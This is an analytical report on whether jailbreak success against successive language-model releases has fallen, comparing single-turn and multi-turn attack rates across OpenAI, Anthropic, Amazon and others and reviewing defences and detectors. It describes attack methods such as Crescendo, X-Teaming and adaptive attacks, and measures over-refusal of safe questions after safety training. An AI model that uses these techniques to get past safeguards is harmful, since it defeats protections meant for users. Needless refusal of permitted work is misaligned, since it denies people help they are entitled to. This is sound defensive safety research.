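Few people have run the same jailbreak test on successive models from one developer. The usable evidence is OpenAI's own tests, the MT-JailBench results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and four pairs of successive models that happen to be among the 15 in Cisco's study. There appear to be no published success rates for human red-teamers on successive releases. The UK AI Security Institute's figures measure effort instead, and show expert attacks taking longer.

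Only one of these comparisons, GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, resembles the popular account, in which single-turn success falls while multi-turn success holds steady. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, multi-turn success fell steeply while single-turn scores stayed about the same. In the other comparisons with results for both kinds of attack, the two rates fell together, rose together or hardly moved.

### OpenAI's changing jailbreak test

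OpenAI publishes jailbreak results in its models' system cards, but it changed the test at least three times between August 2025 and September 2026.

| Release | Jailbreak test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | StrongReject, static prompts | about the same as o3 and GPT-4o |
| GPT-5.2 | StrongReject without the easiest prompts | Thinking version better than GPT-5.1's, Instant version worse |
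| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | adaptive multi-turn attackers | large gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, smaller gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | same description as for GPT-5.4 | chart without comment |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | a new static set, plus adaptive multi-turn attackers | better than earlier models on both |

OpenAI adapted StrongReject, an academic benchmark, into what is essentially a static single-turn test. It inserted a known jailbreak into a harmful request from its other test sets, and automated graders checked whether the reply broke the company's policies. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that GPT-5 scored comparably to o3 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so single-turn success on this test did not clearly fall over about 15 months. The same article reports that several groups of researchers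 had already jailbroken GPT-5.

The scores probably had little room to improve. By the time of GPT-5.2, OpenAI considered the test "highly saturated" and removed the examples on which all its models, including GPT-4o, were consistently safe.

Removing prompts that no model fails on raises measured jailbreak success rates even though the models have not changed. In an invented example, an older model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and a newer one on 10, for success rates of 2% and 1%. If no model fails on 900 of the prompts, deleting those raises the rates to 20% and 10%. The newer model still fails half as often, but the gap grows from one percentage point to ten. Someone who compared the newer model's 10% on the reduced set with the older model's 2% on the full set would wrongly conclude that safety had become much worse.

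On the filtered test, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Instant, the version for quick answers, did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant but better than the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI traced some of the errors to its graders. So single-turn jailbreak success didn't clearly fall with every release, even on one developer's own test.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. In its results for GPT-5.1, OpenAI lists GPT-5 Instant twice, as it stood on 15 August and on 3 October.

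OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a harder test that replaces StrongReject. OpenAI derived it from red-teaming exercises, and the attacker can adapt and escalate during a conversation. Before Astra, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is the only step for which OpenAI has described results on both tests. The Thinking model improved on both, which is evidence against a divergence between them at that step. The tests use different units, so these results can't be used to measure the size of the gap.

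"Large" and "smaller" gains are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI scores the multi-turn test by its worst-case defender success rate, which counts one unsafe reply in n attempts as a failure. If each attempt breaks the model with probability p, independently of the others, the pass rate is

(1 − p)^n

Readers need to know how many jailbreak attempts were allowed before they can judge how much a release improved. If one hypothetical model fails 2% of attempts and another fails 1%, their pass rates on a single attempt are 98% and 99%, which looks like no progress. Over 100 independent attempts, however, the first has a 13% chance of resisting all of them and the second has a 37% chance.

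### A test made of prompts that broke older models

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both a static test and an adaptive multi-turn test. Its account of the run-up to the launch gives only one pair of figures, for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

This looks like the fall in single-turn success that the popular account describes. But 41% is a surprisingly high rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in mid-2026 and, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, held up against FAR.AI's attacks. The results differ partly because FAR.AI attacked models with their safeguards in place, while OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluations without them.

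The choice of prompts also affects the comparison, because prompts chosen for breaking an old model will make almost any new model look better. Attacker models wrote OpenAI's static set specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and the company says it therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score badly on it. In an extreme case, two equally safe models each fail on a random 20% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that broke the first model, the first fails on all of them and the second on 20%, so the second wrongly appears much safer. Real models from one developer share many weaknesses, so the bias in OpenAI's set is surely smaller. If the company built its cybersecurity figures from the same kind of prompts, though, the fall from 41% to 8.5% overstates the gain.

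OpenAI took half the prompts in each static evaluation from an attacker model that had played no part in producing training data. This checks whether Astra had merely learned to recognise the style of the attackers it trained against, but it doesn't correct for the selection, because the prompts were still aimed at earlier models.

The multi-turn test is fairer in this respect because its attackers respond to whichever model they face. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. This makes the multi-turn gain the more convincing of Astra's two improvements and suggests that progress isn't limited to single prompts, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

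### One model, two scores

Extending OpenAI's series with scores from successive cards can be unreliable, as the March and April 2026 cards show. Both include the company's Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use that OpenAI described as "highly multiturn" at the launch of GPT-5. Both cards score the earlier models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the same nine categories, but 14 of the 18 scores changed in the seven weeks between the cards.

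The largest change was in requests for help with non-violent crime. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies in 16.3% of these conversations, GPT-5.2 in 7.7% and GPT-5.4 in none, and described the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 as statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives 1.0%, 0.7% and zero for the same three models, so most of the trend disappears.

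OpenAI warns that it tests the latest versions of older models and that scores vary somewhat between runs. Neither seems enough to explain a fall from 16.3% to 1.0%, so the company may have corrected an error in the test or the grading. All nine of GPT-5.4's scores are identical in the two cards, which suggests that only the older models' results changed. It is therefore safest to compare columns within the same card.

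The April card makes such a comparison possible for four releases. Besides the Production Benchmarks, it includes simulated conversations in which an adversarial user pushes the model towards unsafe replies about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, adapting to what the model writes. These multi-turn conversations aren't attempts to extract weapons advice, but their results are reported as numbers, unlike those in OpenAI's jailbreak chart. The table gives unsafe replies as a percentage.

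| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, mental health | 24.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Simulated users, emotional reliance | 14.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Simulated users, self-harm | 9.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Production Benchmarks, mean of nine categories | 10.7 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 8.2 |

The last row averages all categories with equal weight. GPT-5.5's average is probably a little too high, because OpenAI found that translation requests, which its policies allow, had lowered the model's score for hate speech. Without hate speech, GPT-5.5 averages 7.6% and GPT-5.4 6.5%.

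Unsafe replies fell sharply from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in every row, but they didn't keep falling with every release. In simulated conversations they fell once more and then rose, while in production conversations they stayed level and then rose slightly. OpenAI describes a similar pattern for multi-turn jailbreaks through GPT-5.4, with most of the improvement in the first step.

The simulated-user figures are rates per message, so they understate how often a conversation contains at least one unsafe reply. If failures were independent, a 6.3% rate per message would produce an unsafe reply in 48% of ten-reply conversations. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the actual share lower.

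### GPT-4o to GPT-5

The largest measured change between two OpenAI models under one outside harness is a drop in the success of multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran the same five automated attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-5. The table shows the ASR per request on each model under the most generous and the strictest conditions, with the relative change in brackets.

| Attack | 50 interactions, attack's own judge | 10 interactions, three judges agree |
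|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 24.1% (−68%) | 67.3% → 18.3% (−73%) |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 81.1% (−12%) | 44.7% → 11.3% (−75%) |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% → 71.1% (−18%) | 17.6% → 7.6% (−57%) |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% → 35.2% (−46%) | 19.5% → 10.7% (−45%) |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% → 56.6% (−36%) | 59.8% → 25.2% (−58%) |

Under the strict conditions, every attack's success rate fell by about half to three-quarters. The success rate of Crescendo, the method most closely associated with the claim that gradual escalation keeps working, fell by about 70% under both sets of conditions. In the strict test, it succeeded on 29 of the 159 requests, down from 107, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

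Lenient judging helps explain why people believe that multi-turn success stayed high. Under Chain of Attack's own judge, the success rates are 92.5% on GPT-4o and 81.1% on GPT-5, which suggests that the new generation of models made little difference. With the same 50 interactions, but counting only successes that three judges agree on, the rates are 49.1% and 20.8%. A judge that accepts nearly everything can't show much improvement because its rates are already near the maximum, just as StrongReject couldn't because its rates were near the minimum.

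Between the same two models, single-turn success was flat on OpenAI's test, while Zhang and colleagues found a steep fall in multi-turn success. On these measures, the gap between the two kinds of attack shrank, contrary to the popular account. The comparison is loose because StrongReject was saturated and may have hidden a fall in single-turn success as well.

Several things other than better safety training could have contributed to the multi-turn result:

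- GPT-5 can reason before it answers and GPT-4o can't. In Cisco's test, switching on reasoning alone halved the multi-turn rate of Grok 4.1 Fast.
- Zhang and colleagues caution that results on commercial models may reflect safeguards around the model, and they mention GPT-5's safety classifiers and monitoring of its reasoning.
- HarmBench, the source of the requests, became public in early 2024, so developers had plenty of time to study it before releasing GPT-5.
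- The attacks may have aged. Crescendo is older than either model, and an attacker in 2026 wouldn't restrict themselves to it.

The last point casts the most doubt on the fall, since a new attack might restore the old success rate. Zhang and colleagues' improved attack, CrescendoX, partly tests this. It beat plain Crescendo on GPT-5, but its 38.7% success rate was about half the 79.3% that Crescendo achieved against GPT-4o with ten interactions and a similar judge, so most of the fall remained.

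An attacker who can choose among methods would use whichever works best on the target model. In the strict test, that was Crescendo on GPT-4o, with a 67.3% success rate, and X-Teaming on GPT-5, with 25.2%. The highest success rate therefore fell by 63% between the two models, somewhat less than Crescendo's did, so tracking Crescendo alone slightly exaggerates the improvement.

### Four release pairs in Cisco's test

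Conley and Chang describe their study as a snapshot and list longitudinal testing as future work. But all 15 models faced the same lists of prompts, under what Cisco calls the same harness, and they include four pairs of a model and its successor. The mismatch between Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn requests matters less within a pair, because it affects both models in roughly the same way.

| Release pair | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference, in points | Ratio |
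|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 4.74% → 2.74% | 23.50% → 24.68% | 18.8 → 21.9 | 5.0 → 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 2.19% → 3.6% | 11.16% → 16.20% | 9.0 → 12.6 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | both 2.19–3.64% | 12.97% → 13.36% | both about 9 to 11 | both about 4 to 6 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | 63.61% → 34.05% | 28.87% → 7.89% | −34.7 → −26.2 | 0.5 → 0.2 |

The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media's report on the study. Conley and Chang give a range for all the Claude models, which means the single-turn figure for the Sonnet models cannot have changed by more than 1.45 points in either direction.

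Of the four pairs, only the GPT pair followed the expected pattern. Single-turn and multi-turn success rates both rose for Opus, both fell for Nova, and hardly changed for Sonnet.

To judge which changes are larger than chance, one can apply the usual 95% margin for the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ trials:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The multi-turn rates come from about 466 attacks in about 97 conversations per model. The table gives two margins of error for each rate. The smaller one treats the attacks as independent, and the larger one treats each conversation as a single trial.

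| Release pair | Change in single-turn ASR | Change in multi-turn ASR | Multi-turn margin if attacks are independent | Multi-turn margin if each conversation is one trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | −2.0 ± 1.2 | +1.2 | ± 5.5 | ± 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | +1.4 ± 1.0 | +5.0 | ± 4.4 | ± 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | within ± 1.45 | +0.4 | ± 4.3 | ± 9.5 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −29.6 ± 3.0 | −21.0 | ± 4.8 | ± 10.5 |

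GPT-5.4 failed on about 55 single prompts, compared with 95 for GPT-5.2, so its single-turn improvement is probably real. The multi-turn change is well within the margin of error. Even on the more favourable assumption, Cisco's data are compatible with anything from a four-point fall in the multi-turn rate to a rise of nearly seven points. "Stayed high" fairly describes the two measurements, but the test was too small to reliably detect a modest improvement. With 466 attacks per model and a rate of about 25%, the true rate has to change by around eight points for a test like this to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a five-point change would take nearly 1,200 independent attacks per model, and a one-point change about 29,000.

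Whether the GPT pair shows a divergence depends on how one measures the gap. The difference between the two rates grew by 3.2 points, but the margin of error is at least 5.6 points, so there is no good evidence that it grew. The ratio of the two rates rose from 5.0 to 9.0. If attacks are independent, the true increase in the ratio is between 1.2-fold and 2.7-fold, which would be a real divergence. If each conversation counts as one trial, the range is from no increase to 3.3-fold.

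That ratio rose because 40 of the 2,006 single prompts stopped working. The difference between the single-turn and multi-turn success rates is more useful for choosing a model to deploy, since it measures how many extra attacks succeed. Cisco's test detected no change in multi-turn success between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's own multi-turn test found a small improvement between the same two releases, which is well within Cisco's margin of error.

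GPT-5.4's gain on single prompts may also be partly due to how Cisco's team chose the prompts. The team picked them partly for their high success rates, and if those rates came from tests on older models, the list favours newer ones, as OpenAI's static set for Astra does. Conley and Chang don't say which models the prompts had succeeded against.

OpenAI's record is closest to a persistent gap between single-turn and multi-turn success, with both rates falling. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the multi-turn rate fell steeply while the published single-turn test result stayed at its ceiling. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, results on OpenAI's tests improved on both measures, as did Astra's compared with its predecessors. The exception is GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, where single-turn resistance improved but multi-turn resistance may not have. The best-known paired study covers that step, and someone who looked only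 at that step would arrive at the popular account.

### Claude models got no safer in Cisco's test

The results for Anthropic's models fit neither the popular account nor a pattern of steady improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 44 of the 2,006 single-turn prompts and Opus 4.6 on about 73, a small increase but larger than its margin of error. Multi-turn attack success rose five points, which is just outside the margin of error if attacks are independent and well inside it if they aren't, so that increase may be noise. Still, both estimates are worse for Opus 4.6, and any bias in Cisco's prompts towards newer models would have helped it.

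The Opus result also counts against a common explanation for falling single-turn rates, that they come from rising general capability. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues that Conley and Chang cite, found that scores on static robustness tests tend to rise with a model's general capability, while scores on adaptive tests tend to rise much less. If that held for every release, more capable models would resist single prompts better without any special effort by their makers, and the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success would widen. Opus 4.6, the more capable model of the pair, did slightly worse on single prompts. One pair can't refute a correlation across many models, but it shows that the correlation is too loose to predict the next release.

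Cisco's recommended checks for companies wouldn't have caught the change in Opus. Cisco proposes holding back a release if success rates for the three most effective single-turn techniques, or the three weakest content types, rise by more than three points. Opus 4.6's overall single-turn rate rose by 1.4 points, although individual techniques may have moved more. Its 12.6-point gap was below Cisco's 15-point threshold for a manual review. None of the checks compares a model's multi-turn rate with its predecessor's, which would reveal the trend.

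Sonnet showed no detectable change on either measure. Two pairs of releases, one with an ambiguous increase and one flat, are too few to establish a trend for Anthropic. In both generations, multi-turn rates were about four to six times the single-turn rates.

They also describe models that Anthropic has since replaced. In the automated red-team campaign against newer Claude models, Fable 5.1 gave about twice as many harmful replies as its predecessor, Fable 5. If both models were tested with the same effort, Fable 5.1 would be another release that was easier to break than the one before it. But raw counts depend on the number of attempts, and they don't separate single-turn from multi-turn jailbreaks.

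### Amazon's multi-turn rate fell further

Amazon's two models show the clearest trend in Cisco's data. Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn success rate was 21 points lower than Nova Lite's, and this drop holds even if each conversation counts as only one trial. The single-turn rate fell by almost 30 points, but the multi-turn rate fell more in proportion, by 73% compared with 46%. Amazon therefore seems to have made at least as much progress against multi-turn attacks as against single-turn ones, contrary to the popular account.

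The negative gap on both models probably reflects the different requests in Cisco's two tests. Single-prompt jailbreak success fell from 64% on Nova Lite to 34% on Nova 2 Lite, but Nova Lite was very weak to begin with, so this drop isn't directly comparable to the last few percentage points that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to remove. Nova 2 Lite still failed on more than ten times as many single prompts as GPT-5.4.

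### Google and xAI

Cisco's study doesn't compare successive releases from Google or xAI because it tested only one model from each company, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, though it tested Grok with reasoning both on and off. Neither model had the low single-turn rate that the popular account starts from. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 18% of single prompts and Grok 4.1 Fast on at least 24%.

Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, cost under $300 on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so Google's safeguards were still easy to break after the newer release. That price can't be compared with an attack success rate from another harness, so it doesn't show whether the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates grew or shrank.

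xAI has one usable release comparison, from the same leaderboard, on which Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only against biological jailbreaks. FAR.AI's prepared attacks are close to a single-turn test, so on that evidence xAI had made little general progress even on the easier half of the problem. No comparable pair exists for multi-turn attacks on Grok.

Anyone who builds a multi-turn series for xAI will also have to use the same attack on each release. In Zhang and colleagues' test, CrescendoX's success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was over 20 points higher than Crescendo's. A tester who ran Crescendo on one Grok release and CrescendoX on the next could find a 20-point decline in safety between two equally robust models.

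## Whether training on fixed sets of prompts explains the gap

The usual explanation for the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is that developers train models to refuse a fixed set of harmful prompts, which doesn't cover conversations. Experiments support much of this reasoning, but it mainly predicts a gap between fixed tests and attackers who adapt to the model's responses, and attackers can also adapt single-turn prompts.

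### The argument step by step

The explanation depends on four premises:

1. Refusal training lowers a model's average failure rate over prompts that the developer chose.
2. The attacker chooses an input after training ends, and looks for one on which the model fails.
3. A conversation can be harmful as a whole even if no single message in it is.
4. The developer's training set consists mostly of single messages.

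Premises 1 and 2 concern different quantities. Let p_θ(x) be the chance that a model with parameters θ gives harmful help in reply to input x. Training on prompts drawn from a distribution D looks for the parameters with the lowest average:

min_θ E_{x∼D}[p_θ(x)]

An attacker who can send any input in a set A gets the maximum:

max_{x∈A} p_θ(x)

To protect against that attacker, a developer would have to solve a harder problem:

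min_θ max_{x∈A} p_θ(x)

A model's average failure rate can be close to zero even when its failure rate on a few inputs is close to one, because those inputs hardly affect the average.

Suppose, with invented figures, that training cuts the ASR from 40% to 2% on the kinds of prompt it covers and leaves it at 60% on all others. If 5% of a benchmark's prompts are uncovered, the ASR on that benchmark is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%.

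| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covered prompts | 40% | 2% |
| Uncovered prompts | 60% | 60% |
| Benchmark with 5% uncovered prompts | 41% | 4.9% |
| Attacker who picks freely | 60% | 60% |

If the next release covered half of the remaining prompts in the benchmark, the reported rate would fall again, to about 3.5%, and the attacker would still succeed 60% of the time. Fixed tests would show steady progress over several releases even though attackers succeeded as often as before. In practice an attacker has to search for the uncovered prompts, so the real success rate would depend on the attack budget.

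The uncovered prompts in this example could all be single messages in an unusual style. The argument explains a gap between single-turn and multi-turn success only if conversations make up much of the uncovered part. Premises 3 and 4 add this condition.

Training on fixed sets of prompts may cause the gap through mismatched generalisation, an older explanation for jailbreaks reviewed in *AMT-X* (2026), which presents a red-teaming method. In this account, a model's abilities extend to more kinds of input than its safety training does. A model can follow a request spread over six messages because it has read a vast amount of dialogue, but it may have seen few examples of refusing such requests.

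Li, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument in *TRACE*. They note that the conversations a model has in use depend partly on its own replies, and so differ from any dataset fixed in advance. They define a model's trajectory risk as the expected number of unsafe replies over T turns. They prove that two models can have identical training loss on single prompts even if one gives an unsafe reply at every turn and the other never does, so their trajectory risks differ by T, the largest difference possible.

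This proves only that a low training loss can't guarantee safe conversations, not that trained models fail in them. The proof also applies to training on any finite set of examples, including conversations.

Li, Li and colleagues also work out when single-turn training does carry over. Their bound on the new model's trajectory risk is

R_T ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

B is the risk the original model would pose in the conversations the new model is used in. ρ is the share of that risk covered by training, meaning that training included a prompt with the same harmful intent. Training cut the chance of unsafe text on those prompts by a factor of at least e^Δ. That chance may differ between a conversation and its matching prompt by a factor of up to e^ε. L is any increase in risk outside the covered share.

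Suppose training achieves the 20-fold cut from the invented example, covers 95% of the risk and causes no increase elsewhere. If a conversation and its matching prompt are equally risky, the bound is about 10% of B. If their risks can differ by a factor of 2.7, the bound rises to 40% of B. If they can differ by a factor of about 4.5, the theorem no longer guarantees any reduction. So training that covers harmful topics well may still protect poorly against harmful conversations if the model reacts to the form of a request as well as its intent.

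### Fixed tests and attackers who react

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

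Three of the defences trained a model on examples of attacks, so they directly test the fixed-distribution argument. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on a static benchmark, and an adaptive search raised it to 96%. The adaptive attack also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ and on 100% of the HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers.

Scale AI's human red-teamers succeeded on about half of their requests against RR, a defence built on the Circuit Breakers method. A language model broke Circuit Breakers completely by proposing prompts and learning from the scores they received, without needing a conversation with the target. If limited training coverage is the weakness, this is the expected result, and it suggests that an attacker's ability to react matters more than the number of turns.

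The study has limits as evidence about frontier models. Of the defences tested, only Circuit Breakers and RPO mainly target jailbreaks. The others address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker large resources to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take.

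They compare their results with the history of image classifiers. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of manipulated images failed against new manipulations. Classifiers became robust only when researchers generated fresh attacks during training, which approximates the min-max problem above, and even then only to the kinds of attack used in training.

Memorised attack prompts can't fully explain the gap. Li and colleagues at Scale AI tested only defences that developers hadn't optimised against a particular attack, and people still broke them. One of these defences, LAT, trains the model against worst-case disturbances of its activations, but that evidently didn't cover everything a person could type.

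### Capability doesn't explain the fall in single-turn success

The argument also assumes that refusal training lowered single-turn ASR, but more capable models might resist bad inputs better anyway. The usual source for this idea is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which combined a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for 26 chat models, then correlated that score with the models' ranking on each safety test. A positive correlation means more capable models resisted better.

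| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI, trick questions about what a text implies | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE, questions with typos and rewording | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++, a harder version | 45.8% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP, jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% |
| GCG, jailbreaks that add a string of characters | −28.4% |

The positive results all come from tests that require the model to answer questions correctly, so it isn't surprising that better models score higher. The correlation is negative on jailbreaks. With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% could easily be due to chance, so the table gives little evidence that capable models are easier to jailbreak and none that they are harder.

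All three jailbreak sets consist of prompts that researchers prepared in advance and sent unchanged to every model, so Ren and colleagues' distinction between static and dynamic attacks doesn't fit well. A better distinction is between a model's ability to do something, which ANLI tests, and its willingness, which jailbreaks test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may differ for models that reason before replying. Still, on this evidence, the low single-turn rates of recent Claude and GPT models probably come from deliberate safety work.

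### Detectors built for single prompts

A safety tool that looks for harmful messages should miss a conversation that is harmful only as a whole. Sheta and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's text with the opening of a compliant reply, calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely, and compares the result with the pattern that known harmful prompts produce.

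They ran the detector on the user messages from 537 human jailbreaks in Scale's MHJ dataset and from 149 successful Crescendo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they also ran it on 2,000 real conversations, most of them harmless. Each score below is the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attacks | One message at a time | Three at a time | All messages together |
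|---|---|---|---|
| Human jailbreaks (MHJ) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Crescendo fits the idea that no single message shows the harm. Its messages were individually indistinguishable from ordinary ones, and longer stretches of them looked less suspicious than ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to the messages' neutral, formal wording and to the harmful material appearing in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't read. Human jailbreaks fit the idea less well, because many contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself, and adding the rest of the conversation weakened the signal.

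The most striking drop in the study came from changing the harmless conversations rather than the number of turns. Given three messages at a time, the detector scored 0.98 on the human jailbreaks when the harmless conversations were 183 polished examples written by a language model, and 0.76 when they were real. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. The attacks were the same in both tests, so the failure comes from relying on a fixed distribution of harmless conversations.

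The detector also performed close to chance on another model, Qwen2.5 7B, so its own weaknesses may explain some of its failures. Its results still show that a single-prompt tool can miss a conversational attack. A language model has more information because it reads its own replies as well as the user's messages. But reading the whole conversation doesn't guarantee detection, since the conversation monitor that Pratap and colleagues tested also missed most successful jailbreaks.

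### Training on conversations

If models are vulnerable in conversations because training left conversations out, adding them to training should help. Several groups have tried this on small open-weight models. For comparison, the table also includes *TRACE*, which used only single prompts. The last column gives the share of questions the model wrongly refused in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

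| Method and model | Training examples | Multi-turn ASR before and after | Needless refusals before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA, Zephyr 7B | conversations | 74.5% → 23.5% | 28.3% → 23.1% |
| MTSA, Llama 2 7B | conversations | 50.5% → 24.0% | 34.0% → 25.2% |
| ShallowDefend, Llama 3.1 8B | conversations | 40.1% → 7.1% | 10.0% → 21.6% |
| ShallowDefend, Qwen3 8B | conversations | 53.9% → 6.6% | 7.2% → 26.4% |
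| TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | single prompts | 59.9% → 27.1% | 5.5% → 17.2% |

The rows use different attacks and judges, so only the change within a row is meaningful. Even the same untrained Llama 3.1 8B has a needless-refusal rate of 10.0% in one study and 5.5% in another.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, came closest to the min-max problem. They trained one model to attack another in conversations of up to five turns, trained both on the results, and repeated this three times, so the attacks kept changing as the defence improved. They judged each reply both on its own and by how the conversation ended.

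The improvement extended to attacks not used in training. On Zephyr, ActorAttack's ASR fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%, about the same proportional drop as for MTSA's own attacker. Harmful replies on BeaverTails, a single-turn test, also fell by half. This is better transfer than the fixed-distribution argument would suggest, but nobody designed a new attack against the finished models, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences in their study.

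Guo and colleagues report conflicting effects on needless refusals. Their table shows fewer on XSTest after training, but their text gives a 5.62% increase in the over-refusal rate. Later evidence suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, applied the MTSA method to two other models with their own training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, needless refusals hardly changed, but multi-turn ASR fell only from 40.1% to 30.8%. On Qwen3 8B, multi-turn ASR fell from 53.9% to 15.2%, but needless refusals on XSTest rose from 7.2% to 38.4%.

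ShallowDefend makes the model write a short assessment of what the user wants, then decide whether to comply or refuse before replying. Ma and colleagues trained it on five families of multi-turn attack mixed equally with harmless dialogues, rewarding only the final turn. The table gives the better of their two versions for each model, averaged over five sets of conversations. After training, ASR was about 3% or less on four of the sets, but on the human conversations in MHJ it was 29% for Llama and 25% for Qwen.

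The coverage problem also seems to affect training on conversations. This training protected the models well against automated attacks, including some from collections absent from the training data, but much less well against the human-written attacks in MHJ. That was true even though two of the five training families used tactics from MHJ's list and the MHJ attacks were recordings that couldn't react to the new models.

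Ma and colleagues' two models refused two to four times as many safe questions after training. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a model that also reads images, where ASR fell from 48.9% to 28.1% with some evidence of over-refusal. A likely cause is that every sensitive conversation in the training data is an attack, so the model learns to refuse the subject. TRACE, a method unrelated to Li, Li and colleagues' method of the same name, tries to prevent this. Its training data includes 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones, and others built from 600 sensitive but legitimate requests. In this last group, earlier turns lead up to the request gradually, as they would in an attack.

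### Single prompts can protect conversations

The *TRACE* results are the best evidence against the simplest form of the explanation. Li, Li and colleagues trained five models on 400 single-turn examples, each pairing a harmful request with a safe and an unsafe reply. The average attack success rate over seven multi-turn attacks roughly halved on the three smaller models and fell from 47.1% to 34.4% on Qwen 3.6 27B.

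They also trained each model on the same 400 examples with seven existing methods. On Qwen 3.6 27B, all seven raised multi-turn ASR, to between 54.7% and 59.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, five of the seven did. The data were identical, so the difference came from how the training used them.

Standard methods score a whole reply. TRACE finds which words of a safe reply express the refusal by comparing the model with a copy whose ability to refuse has been removed. It then gives extra weight to the words that lead up to the refusal. In unsafe replies, it penalises the words where the model has drifted towards harmful text, along with the likely alternatives to those words.

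Some of the gain comes from refusing more often, as the table shows, but not all of it. At a milder setting, TRACE wrongly refused 12.2% of safe questions and had a multi-turn ASR of 31.3%, while W-DOOR, an existing method, wrongly refused 11.8% and had an ASR of 59.3%.

The gap didn't close, however. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG's single-turn ASR fell from 18.6% to 3.3%, while the multi-turn average fell from 59.9% to 27.1%. The gap shrank from 41 points to 24, but the ratio grew from about 3 to about 8. X-Teaming still succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen 3.5 9B, down from 95.0%. Five of the seven attacks reacted to the model's replies, but none was designed to defeat TRACE.

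### Rival explanations

Limited coverage competes with several other explanations, which predict different results.

| Explanation | Prediction | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited coverage | Attackers who react beat fixed lists even with single prompts, and training on conversations helps least against unfamiliar ones | Good |
| More attempts | The gap disappears when both attackers get the same number of tries | Partial |
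| Each step is acceptable alone | Checking messages separately misses the attack, and putting the steps in one prompt exposes it | Good for Crescendo, poor for human attacks |
| Refusal weakens over long histories | Success rises with length, and cutting the history hurts the attacker | Poor |
| Too little reasoning before the reply | Making the model reason first lowers multi-turn ASR the most | Good on some models |

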